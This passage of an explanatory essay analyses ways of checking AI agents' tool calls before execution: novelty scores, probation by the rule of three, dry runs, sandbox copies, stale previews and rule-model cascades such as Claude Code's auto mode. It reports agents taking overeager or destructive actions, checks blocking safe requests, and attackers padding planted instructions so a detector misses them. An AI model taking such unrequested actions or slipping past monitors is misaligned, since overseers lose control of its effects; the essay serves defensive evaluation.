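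Results were far below the average on failures involving tools. In one test set, the assistant pretended that a missing tool existed or that a failed call had succeeded. The best combination caught 0.7% of these cases, and every method caught less than 3%. Feng and colleagues point out that perplexity is averaged over the conversation, so a few unusual words have little effect on it. One sentence about a replacement lamp in an otherwise ordinary refund request would also have little effect.

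The guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, although the guard alone flagged none. The detector correctly identified Swahili as unfamiliar, but the conversations were safe. An operator should therefore check unfamiliar inputs rather than refuse them automatically.

These results are also a reason not to use a low novelty score to waive a check that the risk tier requires. The score can be used to add checks, and combining a count with a distance measure helps because they miss different cases. Attackers may also be able to influence the score. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the share of hijacked sessions caught by their count-based detector fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, because the detector relied heavily on the length of tool results. They didn't test whether the longer attacks still worked on the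 agents.

### How much novelty to expect

The operator can estimate how many new kinds of call will arrive without knowing what they will be. The method, called Good–Turing estimation, appeared in a 1953 paper by I. J. Good. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. If a record contains n calls and f₁ kinds that occur exactly once, then

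chance that the next call is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n.

If we remove one call from a record of n calls, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that call was the sole example. If f₁ calls are the sole examples of their kinds, then a fraction f₁/n of the calls would have been new to a record of the others.

Suppose the invented service keeps a record of its latest 1,000,000 calls, and 50,000 kinds appear in it exactly once. The estimate is 50,000/1,000,000, or 5%, which means about 50,000 calls of unseen kinds a day. An appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error of such estimates. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

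1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For a million calls and 95% confidence, this is about half a percentage point, so the true share should lie between 4.5% and 5.5%.

The bound assumes that calls are independent and come from an unchanging mix, and a product recall would break both assumptions. The estimate also depends on how the operator defines kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases as separate kinds inflates it. The estimate is still useful for testing a detector. If the estimated novelty rate is 5% but a distance measure flags only 0.5% of calls, either the kinds are too narrow or the distance threshold is too loose.

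A kind of input that has occurred twice is no longer unseen, but two examples are too few to judge by. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to estimate how much of the traffic belongs to kinds with fewer than some required number of examples, which the operator still has to choose.

### When a kind stops being new

If a kind of call is harmful with probability p, the chance that n independent checks find no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n clean checks, the operator can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It explains the figures of 1,500 and 30,000 calls given earlier, and it shows how long a track record takes to build:

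| Harm rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | At 200 calls a day | At 2 calls a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 7.5 days | 2 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | 41 years |

The table assumes that a check never misses harm. The invented service's dry run catches only 80% of harmful calls, so the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 37,500 clean dry runs. If one check finds harm, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 47,000 checks. The 4.7/n bound applies only if the failure happened by chance. If it came from a misreading that the agent will repeat, the operator should fix the cause and start counting again.

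Independence is also easy to overestimate. The agent would probably handle all 2,000 recall requests in the earlier example the same way, so clean results would be weak evidence of how it would handle the same request in different circumstances.

### A probation schedule

The rule of three suggests checking every early call of a new kind and then reducing the share as the evidence builds. For a reversible kind that arrives 200 times a day, with checks that catch all harm, the schedule could look like this:

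| Share of calls checked | Total clean checks by the end | Length of stage | Most unchecked harmful calls a day, at the start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1,500 | 7.5 days | 0 |
| Half, chosen at random | 6,000 | 45 days | 0.2 |
| One in ten, chosen at random | 30,000 | 1,200 days | 0.09 |

The last column is the number of unchecked calls multiplied by the upper bound on the harm rate. When the second stage begins, 100 calls a day go unchecked and the bound is 1 in 500, so at most about 0.2 unchecked calls a day are harmful.

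Checking less saves effort but slows the collection of evidence. Under this schedule, gathering enough evidence to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes more than three years, compared with 150 days under full checking. The delay doesn't matter much for reversible calls, since 0.2 harmful calls a day do 0.2 units of harm. The same number of harmful irreversible calls would do 20 units of harm a day, so the operator should check every irreversible call for much longer. Even after 150 days of clean checks, stopping would still risk up to 2 units of harm a day from irreversible calls.

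Rare kinds of input may never gather enough evidence of their own to finish probation. vCache, an earlier semantic cache, learns a separate rule for each stored answer and doesn't reuse an answer until it has at least four labels (records of whether reuse would have been correct). Cui and colleagues found that 33% to 64% of vCache's decisions involved an answer with fewer than four. Their own cache, which shares labels among paraphrases, reused 40% more answers than vCache on three of the streams and stayed within the error limit in all 15 combinations. The shop could similarly combine its evidence on refunds for broken lamps, vases and mirrors, provided there is good reason to think the agent handles them equally well.

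Probation should start again when the conditions under which the evidence was gathered change. If the shop changes its refund tool, every kind of call that uses the tool needs new checks. A new model in the agent affects every kind of call at once, but the hypothetical service can dry-run only one call in ten. So it could move a tenth of its traffic to the new model first and dry-run all of those calls.

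A change in the mix of inputs is harder to notice. Cui and colleagues tested a method that set its threshold on the first tenth of a stream and then kept it fixed. When different classes of request arrived one after another, wrong answers ended up at 11.4 to 12.5 times the limit. A rise in the Good–Turing estimate can signal such a change. In the invented service, a rise from 5% to 8% would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the operator should increase the checks again before finding out which requests had changed.

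### What each check teaches

Checking a novel call can prevent harm from that call, and the result also helps with later ones. If the shop checks the first recall request and finds that the agent has misread it, it can correct the agent before the other 1,999 refunds are made. The shop learns almost nothing from one more clean check on a kind of call that has already had 30,000 clean checks.

A few results can also improve the detector. When Feng and colleagues added just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for their distance measure, the share of Swahili conversations it wrongly flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%. The measure caught 44.8% of the unfamiliar failures, the same as before. Stored verdicts can save money too. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a language model to judge the system operations that a coding agent's tool calls trigger. It relies on cached decisions and preset rules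 so that the model judges only key decisions. It adds 47 seconds and $0.0036 to a harmless task, while the closest existing defence adds 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost.

The benefit depends on whether the results are correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a version of vCache that marked a stored answer as correct whenever it matched the model's new answer. Between 62% and 92% of the answers it reused were wrong, because the model was often wrong. If a shop counted a refund as clean because a second run of the agent produced the same refund, it could let a repeated mistake through probation. It would be safer to compare the refund with evidence the agent didn't produce, such as the bank's record of the payment and the warehouse's record of what the shop sent.

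## What a dry run can and cannot show

Under the probation schedule, a clean dry run counts as evidence that a call would have done no harm. The strength of that evidence depends on how the dry run makes its prediction. Payment software that calculates the entries it would write can use the current balance, while a language model has to guess the balance unless somebody supplies it. Even an accurate prediction covers only some of a live call's possible effects, and it may be out of date by the time the call runs.

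### Validating the call

The simplest dry run predicts only whether the target system would accept the call, not what the call would do, which makes it similar to the rule-based gates described earlier. For a shell command, software can parse the text without running it, check whether the program exists and compare each option with the program's help text.

Althoubi measured how well this works on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. The 1,986 valid commands came from a human-maintained collection of examples. Althoubi altered commands to make equal numbers of four kinds of invalid ones: those with a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option or an invalid short option. Together, the three tests caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones, in a median time of 2.55 milliseconds.

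The tests for syntax and for the program's existence caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. This perfect score follows from the set-up, since Althoubi used the same two standard utilities to label those commands invalid. The option test caught 91.6% of the invalid options. It also caused all 198 false alarms, because the software had failed to extract some real options from the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and warning the agent about a suspicious option. With one ambiguous kind of option ignored, this design issues warnings for 7% of valid commands.

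These errors were artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, all of them valid, so nobody knows what share of an agent's actual mistakes such tests would catch. The tests can't catch a valid call with a harmful effect.

### Asking the target system for a preview

Some systems can work out the effect of a change without making it. HashiCorp's program Terraform sets up servers and other infrastructure from configuration files. *Create a Terraform plan* explains that the plan command lists the changes that would make the infrastructure match the configuration, without making any of them. A plan in another HashiCorp tutorial names each resource Terraform would create and ends with a count of 4 to add, 0 to change and 0 to destroy.

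Software can check that count automatically, which makes it useful at high volume. For example, an operator could let plans with no deletions run and hold the others for a person to review. In the Kiro incident, a preview like this would have listed the deletions, no matter how minor the task sounded.

A preview requires at least one exchange with the target system, and it is available only if the system's developers have built one. It also leaves out some values. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the identifier of a new resource appears as "known after apply" because it doesn't exist until Terraform creates the resource, so a check that depends on the identifier can't run until then.

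The preview also covers only the system that produces it. The shop's payment software could list the ledger entries for a refund, but not the email that another program sends when those entries appear or the loyalty points that a nightly job will take back.

### Running the call on a copy

The operator can also run the call where its effects can be discarded. A database can make a change inside a transaction, let a check read the result and then undo the change. For files, software can copy the project, run the command in the copy and list what changed. That list would have exposed the version of `make clean && make` that deletes the source code, without anyone reading the Makefile.

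Some file systems copy files quickly by letting the copy share storage with the original until one of them changes, a technique called copy-on-write. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a runtime for coding agents that relies on it. Each agent edits, compiles and tests in its own copy of the project without needing approval. It does need approval to commit its combined changes to the original, but one approval can cover an hour of commits.

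All the figures for this system are Zhao's own. Copying a project of 1,000 files and 78 megabytes took 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac and 15.6 to 35.1 milliseconds on Linux, depending on the file system. On one of the Linux file systems, the ordinary copy command took only 9.9 milliseconds, so an operator can get much of this speed without special software. Restoring 200 deliberately corrupted files took 8.7 milliseconds. The rehearsed command itself takes as long as it would live.

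Zhao also applied several approval rules to logs of 28,087 tool calls from 52 real sessions. Asking before every change would have interrupted people on 53% of calls, and a list of permitted commands would have reduced this to 29%. Using copies and asking only before each write-back would have reduced it to 5%, and Zhao's full system to 1.1%. Because these figures are calculated from logs, they don't show how carefully people would review the changes. Zhao's estimates of waiting time also allow five seconds for every prompt, although a day's combined edits take longer to read than one command.

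In Zhao's tests on Linux, a configuration error hid the agents' workspaces from the isolated environment where their commands ran. Attacks on files outside the workspace failed because of this error, and the tests counted the failures as successful defences. Similarly, if a dry run uses a copy that lacks a file or permission the real system has, a harmful command may fail there and look harmless.

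If the copy lasts for the whole task, a check can also cover combinations of calls. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo notes to include ammunition and then sends the aircraft across. Each call is permissible on its own, but together they misuse the marking, which a dry run of the last call on a fresh copy would miss.

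Kekatos and colleagues therefore try each call on a shadow copy that includes the effects of earlier calls, and commit it only if it passes their checks. In simulated missions, an agent that didn't know the rules broke them in most runs without this protection and in none with it. After a refusal, the agent still reached a permitted outcome in four runs out of five.

### Effects that leave the copy

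Discarding a copy undoes only what happened inside it. *Cordon* (2026), a design for transactions around agents' tool calls, therefore treats external effects separately. A transaction T may commit only under this condition:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

C is the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. E is the set of external effects, and W and D make up the local state that the system can restore. So the changes must satisfy the rules, the external effects must still be pending, and the system must have a saved state to return to.

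The alternative is to let external effects happen and compensate for them later, for example by charging a customer who received too large a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires an inverse operation for every external change made since the last checkpoint, but it acknowledges that some changes have none. An agent cannot unsend an email, for example. When several agents work at once, reversing one agent's changes may also disrupt work that other agents have built on them.

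*Atomix* (2026) compares these approaches in a workflow that sends messages through a real mail server. The experimenters interrupted the workflow in five ways, including a tool failure, a timeout and a veto just before commit, and ran 100 trials per method for each. Compensation let messages escape under four of the five kinds of interruption. Restarting from a checkpoint failed under two, because retried calls sent the message again. Holding each message until commit prevented every leak. But when the experimenters deliberately misclassified the effect, the system didn't hold the message and the leak rate rose to 60%, so the method depends on someone classifying the tools correctly.

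Holding an effect back also delays the reply. If the agent needs the bank's response to choose its next step, the operator has to either send the real request or make up a response for the dry run. Zhao's system lets requests to approved outside services go out immediately, so discarding the agent's copy doesn't undo them.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Althoubi points out that automatic rollback responds only to an error, so a silent failure doesn't trigger it.

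### Predicting the outcome with a language model

If the target system has no preview and the operator can't copy it, a language model can predict what a call would do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call such a predictor a text world model and define it as a function

M(current state, proposed action) → description of the next state.

The predictor can be an ordinary language model with suitable instructions, or one trained on records of actions and their results. Web pages are difficult to predict in full because they are long and a typical action changes only a small part, so some predictors describe just the change. In one experiment the survey cites, full predictions of a single step were about 99% accurate in structured text environments. Errors accumulate over longer sequences, so if each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent,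 a 20-step prediction is entirely right about 82% of the time.

In the invented service, 99% accuracy would mean 500 wrong predictions a day across 50,000 novel calls, only 100 of which are harmful. Many of the errors would concern harmless details, but accuracy would probably be lowest on novel calls because they resemble the predictor's examples least. The predictor also can't account for facts missing from its input, such as who owns a computing job. Each prediction takes at least one model call, so it uses about as much computation as an inline check by a language model.

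An agent also has to make good use of the prediction. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that accept images as well as text. The tasks included crossing a grid without falling into a hole and moving objects with a simulated robot arm. Before acting, the agent could try any action in an exact clone of the environment, so the predictions were accurate and any remaining difficulty lay in how the agent used them.

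The smallest Qwen model used the clone in 7% of tasks, GPT-5 in 21% and Llama-4-Maverick in more than 99%. Access to the clone raised average success by one or two percentage points for two models, made no difference for one and lowered it by four to eight points for the other six. Results got worse when Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before every action. Agents often repeated simulations without making progress, or used them to confirm a single plan instead of comparing several.

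The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025 and measured completed tasks, not prevented harm. Its findings are still a reason not to offer the agent the dry run as an optional tool. Instead, the program around the agent can decide when to run one, and a separate rule or person can judge the result.

| Kind of dry run | Main cost | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | A few milliseconds | Calls the system would reject | Valid calls with the wrong effect |
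| Preview | An exchange with a system that supports it | Changes inside that system | Values assigned later and effects elsewhere |
| Run on a copy | Making the copy and running the call | Changes to anything in the copy | Emails, outside services and delayed effects |
| Language model's prediction | At least one model call | Likely effects on systems without a preview | Missing facts and unfamiliar behaviour |

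### When a simulated success fails

A simulation reproduces only the properties its developers included. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps a detailed digital copy of a laboratory robot and its equipment. Each program an agent writes for the robot must first pass a simulated run. When an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, the simulation rejected the move because the tips needed 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to seven tips.

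The simulation tracked volumes and positions but didn't model how liquids mix. In another experiment, the agent wrote a program for a series of dilutions, each of which should have halved a dye's concentration. Instead, each step reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8, because dense dye stayed at the bottom of each well and the robot carried too much of it forward. A person found the cause by watching video of the run. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed the mixing, the factor averaged between 1.92 and 1.99.

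*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simulated success carries over to a real home. In the study, 240 light-switching trials were run in a smart-home simulator and repeated with real lights. All 240 passed in the simulator. In the home, 20 trials failed based on the state the software reported, and 42 failed based on camera footage, which showed that the light hadn't yet changed when the test required it to. Once the lights had settled, all 240 passed. The simulator therefore correctly predicted the final state in every trial, but in 17.5% of trials it was wrong about whether the light would visibly change on time.

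Payments can take days to settle. A bank might accept a refund immediately, then return it the following week because the customer's account has closed. A dry run that predicts the acceptance would look correct on the first day, even though the customer never gets the money.

Adding a second simulator didn't help Zhan and colleagues, because it agreed with the first in every case both could judge, including those where both were wrong about the real lights. Past failures were more informative. A risk estimate based on earlier measurements in the home predicted new failures better than a simpler estimate in all 11 sessions of a later test. In seven of the last eight sessions, however, a table of each device's typical delays predicted them better than either estimate. Operators may therefore get good results from a simple record of where their dry runs have been wrong.

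The failure rates won't transfer to other systems. Most of the evidence comes from lights in one home. At two other sites, Zhan and colleagues found no failures in reported or settled states, because the software there updated its record only after a device confirmed the change. They did not test payments or other business software.

### Between the rehearsal and the live call

Suppose a dry run shows that the customer with the broken lamp hasn't had a refund. Before the live call, a colleague issues the refund by phone. The agent's call then refunds the customer a second time, although the dry run was correct when it ran. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

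If relevant facts change at random at an average rate λ, the chance that a preview is out of date after time t is

1 − e^(−λt).

Suppose the facts behind a typical refund change once a day. For the service's 100,000 daily dry runs, the effect of waiting would be:

| Time from dry run to live call | Chance of being out of date | Out-of-date previews a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 seconds | 0.0035% | 3 or 4 |
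| 10 minutes | 0.69% | 690 |
| 8 hours | 28% | 28,000 |

The longest waits occur when a person has to approve the call, so the gap between the dry run and the real call tends to be widest for the most dangerous actions. Real changes are also more likely during a long wait. For example, a customer who has waited ten minutes in the chat for a refund is more likely than most to phone the shop.

The live call may also differ from the rehearsed one. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that without a saved plan, Terraform creates a new one, which may differ from the plan previewed earlier. By default it asks for approval again, but an automated service may have turned this prompt off. With a saved plan, Terraform makes only the listed changes. An agent that rewrites its refund call after a dry run could likewise choose a different amount or card. The program around the agent should therefore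 store the rehearsed call and run exactly that call. This takes almost no time, but a stored call can't adapt to changes since the dry run.

Rechecking the preconditions at commit deals with those changes. According to an answer in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform gives each snapshot of its recorded state a higher serial number than the last. A saved plan includes the number of the snapshot it was based on, and Terraform compares that number with the latest one before applying the plan. The comparison is quick, but any recorded change can make the plan stale, even an unrelated one. A change made outside Terraform doesn't create a new number.

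The invented service couldn't use one serial number for all its data. It makes about 11.6 state-changing calls a second, so roughly 35 others would run during a 3-second dry run, and nearly every preview would be stale by the time it finished. With a separate version number for each order, only changes to the same order would make a preview stale.

The recheck and the write also must happen in a single step, or another change could happen between them. A database can do this with a conditional write, such as "issue the refund only if the order is still at version 17". If the condition fails, the service needs another 3-second dry run. The operator could instead lock the order from the start of the dry run until the live call finishes. That avoids the repeat, but every other change to the order has to wait.

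For files, a recheck can distinguish conflicting changes from compatible ones. Zhao's system compares the copy the agent started from, the agent's edited version and the current original. It combines edits to different lines, but rejects the whole commit if two agents have changed the same line in incompatible ways. It rejected the commit in all 10 test conflicts. Writing the merged result took 0.42 milliseconds on average.

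Edits to different lines can still conflict, for example if one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name. Compiling the merged copy before the commit caught all 10 conflicts of this kind in Zhao's tests, but every commit then has to wait for the compiler.

Some calls contain a precondition in their text. In Althoubi's tests, edits that quoted the code they were replacing failed cleanly when the code no longer matched, unlike edits by line number. With approximate matching, 97.7% of single edits succeeded after the file had changed, but 2.3% went to the wrong place. Among edits with several parts, 39% went to the wrong place.

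Althoubi then required a close match that was also clearly better than the next candidate. This left one misplaced edit in 8,320 trials. But only 51% of single edits to changed files went through, compared with 98% under the looser rule, so the agent would have to reread the file and retry the others.

The operator can also set previews to expire, which helps when nobody can list every relevant fact. If the facts change once a day and the operator wants no more than one preview in 1,000 to be out of date, the time limit is about 86 seconds. A person who takes ten minutes to approve a refund would exceed it, so software could repeat the dry run after the approval and ask the person again only if the result had changed. This would add 3 seconds to each such call and use another of the day's 100,000 dry runs.

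*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) shows that a command a person has approved can have effects its text doesn't name. Storing the exact command is therefore no substitute for recording the effects the dry run predicted and comparing them with what the live call did.

### Replaying past calls

An operator can measure how accurate a dry run is by replaying past live calls through it and counting how often its predictions differ from the actual results. Each replay has to start from the state that existed just before the call. Otherwise, a refund that the shop has already issued would look like a duplicate. If the operator can't restore old states, it can do dry runs alongside live calls for a few weeks and save the predictions for comparison. In either case, the dry run must not be able to send real messages or payments.

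As in probation, the comparison should use outside evidence such as the bank's record. The operator should check more than once, perhaps after a minute and again after a month, to include delayed effects. Zhan and colleagues also report separately the trials in which they couldn't make a valid comparison. If an operator left those trials out, a dry run could appear reliable just because its mistakes were hard to observe.

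Zhan and colleagues call their main measure false clearance risk:

FCR = P(the live outcome fails | the simulation passes).

Suppose the invented service replays one day's 50,000 novel calls, of which 100 were harmful. Its dry run flags 80 of the harmful calls and, for simplicity, none of the harmless ones. It passes the other 49,920 calls, including 20 harmful ones, so the false clearance risk is 0.04%, or about one in 2,500. One in 500 of all the novel calls was harmful, so a call that passes is about five times less likely to be harmful. But the miss rate is still 20%, which an operator who looked only at the low false clearance risk could easily overlook.

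A small random sample contains too few harmful calls to measure the miss rate. A sample of 3,000 novel calls would include only about six. The operator can add known mistakes from complaints and incident records. If the dry run catches 80 of 100 known mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from roughly 71% to 87%. The true catch rate may be lower, because the records leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

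Harmless disagreements between a dry run and the live call are useful too, since they occur more often than harmful ones and can reveal the same faults. If the dry run predicted two ledger entries and the live call produced three, the operator should find out why, even if the third was harmless. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent replays without a disagreement would support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 replays disagree.

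That claim should cover one tool at a time. If 2,900 of the replays were card refunds and 100 involved gift cards, finding no disagreements would still be consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 3% on gift cards. The shop should replay more gift-card calls before relying on their dry runs, and replay both kinds again whenever the payment software changes.

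## Checking a call before it runs: rules, model classifiers and human approval

The hypothetical service can rehearse 100,000 of its 1,000,000 daily calls. For the rest, any check before execution must judge the call from its text and any available records. A fixed rule can do this in microseconds, a language model takes roughly half a second to a second, and a person needs half a minute or more. Operators combine these checks in a cascade, running the fastest check first and sending only the calls it flags to a slower one.

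### A cascade with two thresholds

*SafeHarness* shows the general form. Its rule engine bases each call's risk score, s, on the tool, the arguments and the file paths. A call that drops a whole database scores 0.95, for example. Two thresholds then determine what happens:

- s < 0.3: run the call
- 0.3 ≤ s < 0.7: ask a language model
- s ≥ 0.7: block the call

The model rates the call safe, unsafe or uncertain. If the rating is uncertain, the model gets a further prompt to judge whether the call more likely came from the user's request or from instructions an attacker planted. If it attributes the call to planted instructions, the software blocks the call and restores the last saved state.

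In the shop, a note on an order might score 0.1 and run at once. A refund to a card added today might score 0.5 and go to the model, and a refund larger than the customer's payment might score 0.9 and be blocked immediately. Raising the lower threshold sends fewer calls to the model, but an approval by the rules is final. If a harmful refund scores 0.2, it never reaches the model, so a better model wouldn't help. Lowering the upper threshold also sends fewer calls to the model, but it blocks some harmless calls that the model would have released.

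The system also becomes stricter when an agent repeatedly breaks constraints. If more than 30% of the agent's last 20 actions broke one, the rules can no longer approve a call alone, and the model must approve it too.

In tests on 200 tasks, with and without attacks, *SafeHarness* reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 51% to 29% for a simple agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent still gave a meaningful response in 94% of tasks, compared with 95% without protection. For a design in which a second agent criticises each action, the share of tasks with a meaningful response fell from 87% to 78%. The tests used simulated tools. They also included other protections, such as filters on incoming text, so the results don't isolate the effect of the cascade. When there was no attack, the system blocked 174 actions by the simple agent. The benchmark contains many requests that an agent ought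 to refuse, so these blocks can't all be counted as false alarms.

A more basic limit of rules is that many conditions can't be written as a pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. The product's built-in permission rules could enforce 16.6% of them according to an automatic classifier, and human labels suggested that even this was too high. The rules can't enforce "Never commit secrets", for example, because permission patterns don't inspect what a file contains. The shop's gates can do more, such as comparing a refund with the payment record, but they can't determine whether "I suppose I could send it back" is a request for a refund.

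### What a second model adds

One language model may be useful for checking another even if both have the same weaknesses, because models can recognise risks that they fail to avoid when acting themselves. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models with 328 risky situations in a simulated environment. The models recognised a risk more than 98% of the time when a question described it in general terms, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They recognised it 60% to 88% of the time when given the full record of an agent's actions, but acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases when they were the agent.

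The researchers then had the same underlying model review each action before it ran, using a short general description of the situation. With GPT-4o, the share of safe outcomes rose from 9% to 72%. Simply telling the agent to be careful raised it to 54%. The situations all came from runs in which an agent had already done something risky, so the low starting figures don't describe ordinary use. The models are also old now, and another model graded the results. Still, the experiment shows that a model can catch a mistake in review that it would make as the agent.

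How well a checking model works also depends on what it reads. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier got worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and tool results. A version that received only the agent's calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore included the user's messages, even though the classifier sometimes misreads them as consent. Anthropic tried to prevent this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the changes it tried did more harm than good.

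An operator can test for this weakness by varying the permission while keeping the action the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this with 50 scenarios, each in four authorisation contexts. The shop could test one refund call after four different messages: a request for a refund, a question about the refund policy, a request for a replacement, and a refund request the customer has since withdrawn. If the check gives the same answer all four times, its answer doesn't depend on whether the customer authorised the refund.

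A check that reads only the request and the command can't detect harm hidden in the tool the command runs. Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With six existing systems, 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Their own system, which runs the command in a copy of the environment and gives a model a short report of the effects, reduced this to 8% and wrongly blocked only 1% of the safe twins. When they gave the model predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but false blocks didn't.

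Wu and colleagues designed these tasks around hidden effects, which suits their system. On an existing benchmark of 682 tasks the gap was smaller, with harm in 6.7% of tasks with their system and 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) described a similar case on his weblog, in which a package's instructions might tell the agent to download model files with a second package, which then steals the user's data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this. When a call's effect depends on code that the check hasn't read, the cascade should send the call to a dry run rather than to a slower model that reads the same text.

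### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode uses a two-stage cascade for the calls that reach its classifier. First, a model told to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the call, the model receives the same text again with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. Only the last instruction differs, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

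Anthropic measured the stages on three sets of calls:

| Calls | Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real calls by its employees' agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses. If the first stage misses a share m of dangerous calls and the second releases a share r of those the first caught, the total miss rate is

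M = m + (1 − m)r.

With M = 0.17 and m = 0.066, r is about 0.11, so careful reasoning released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the quick verdict had caught. It also released about 95% of the harmless calls that the quick verdict had flagged. For the synthetic leaks, r was only about 4%, perhaps because users rarely mean to send secrets to an outside server.

The formula also shows that M can't fall below m. An operator who wants fewer misses than the first stage allows must make that stage stricter or have another check review some of the calls it lets through. The operator can choose those calls at random or by novelty score.

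The miss rates are uncertain because 52 actions is a small set. Nine misses out of 52 would be 17.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so no whole number gives 6.6%, and Anthropic may have averaged the rates over several runs. The 11% release rate represents only five or six actions. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is more certain because it represents about 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, but it describes ordinary work by one company's staff. On the ambiguous requests in the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier blocked 31.9% of safe actions, and an unfamiliar request may resemble those more than routine work.

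Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether text planted by attackers could make agents do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when similar models ran with no permission checks, so the agents themselves resisted nearly every attack and the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The test is good evidence about those agents, but little evidence of how well the cascade would protect an agent that is easier to mislead.

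### The same rates on a million calls

Of the invented service's million daily calls, 195 are harmful. Applying Anthropic's rates to them is only an illustration, because the service issues refunds and Anthropic tested coding agents. The illustration also assumes that the check works equally well on novel and familiar calls.

| Check | Harmless calls blocked | Harmful calls blocked | Harmful calls missed | Correct blocks |
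|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 85,000 | 182 | 13 | 1 in 468 |
| Both stages | 4,000 | 162 | 33 | 1 in 26 |

If the true miss rate is between 9% and 30%, the cascade misses 18 to 58 harmful calls a day. If every blocked call went to a person instead of back to the agent, that person would have to review about 4,160 cases a day, nearly all of them harmless.

The cascade saves a lot of computation because only about 85,000 calls a day reach the second stage, which reasons carefully about each one. If a second-stage check takes 20 times as much computation as a first-stage check, the cascade uses the equivalent of 2.7 first-stage checks per call on average, compared with 20 if every call went straight to the second stage.

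To judge whether the second stage is worthwhile, the service can compare its extra misses with the false blocks it prevents. The second stage lets through about 20 more harmful calls a day, with an expected loss of 221 units, and prevents about 81,000 false blocks. This is about 0.003 units of expected loss for each false block avoided. For calls that are both novel and irreversible, the figure is 0.26 units, nearly a hundred times as much.

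One option is to skip the second stage for novel irreversible calls and hold every one the first stage flags until a person reviews it. This would hold about 434 calls a day, 9 of them harmful. At half a minute each, one person could review them in less than four hours. Whether this helps depends on how many of the 9 harmful calls the reviewer would notice.

### Asking a person

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest comparison so far of people and a classifier in this role. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same ones (89%).

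Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands the testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two combinations follow from these numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Adding such a reviewer after the classifier would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

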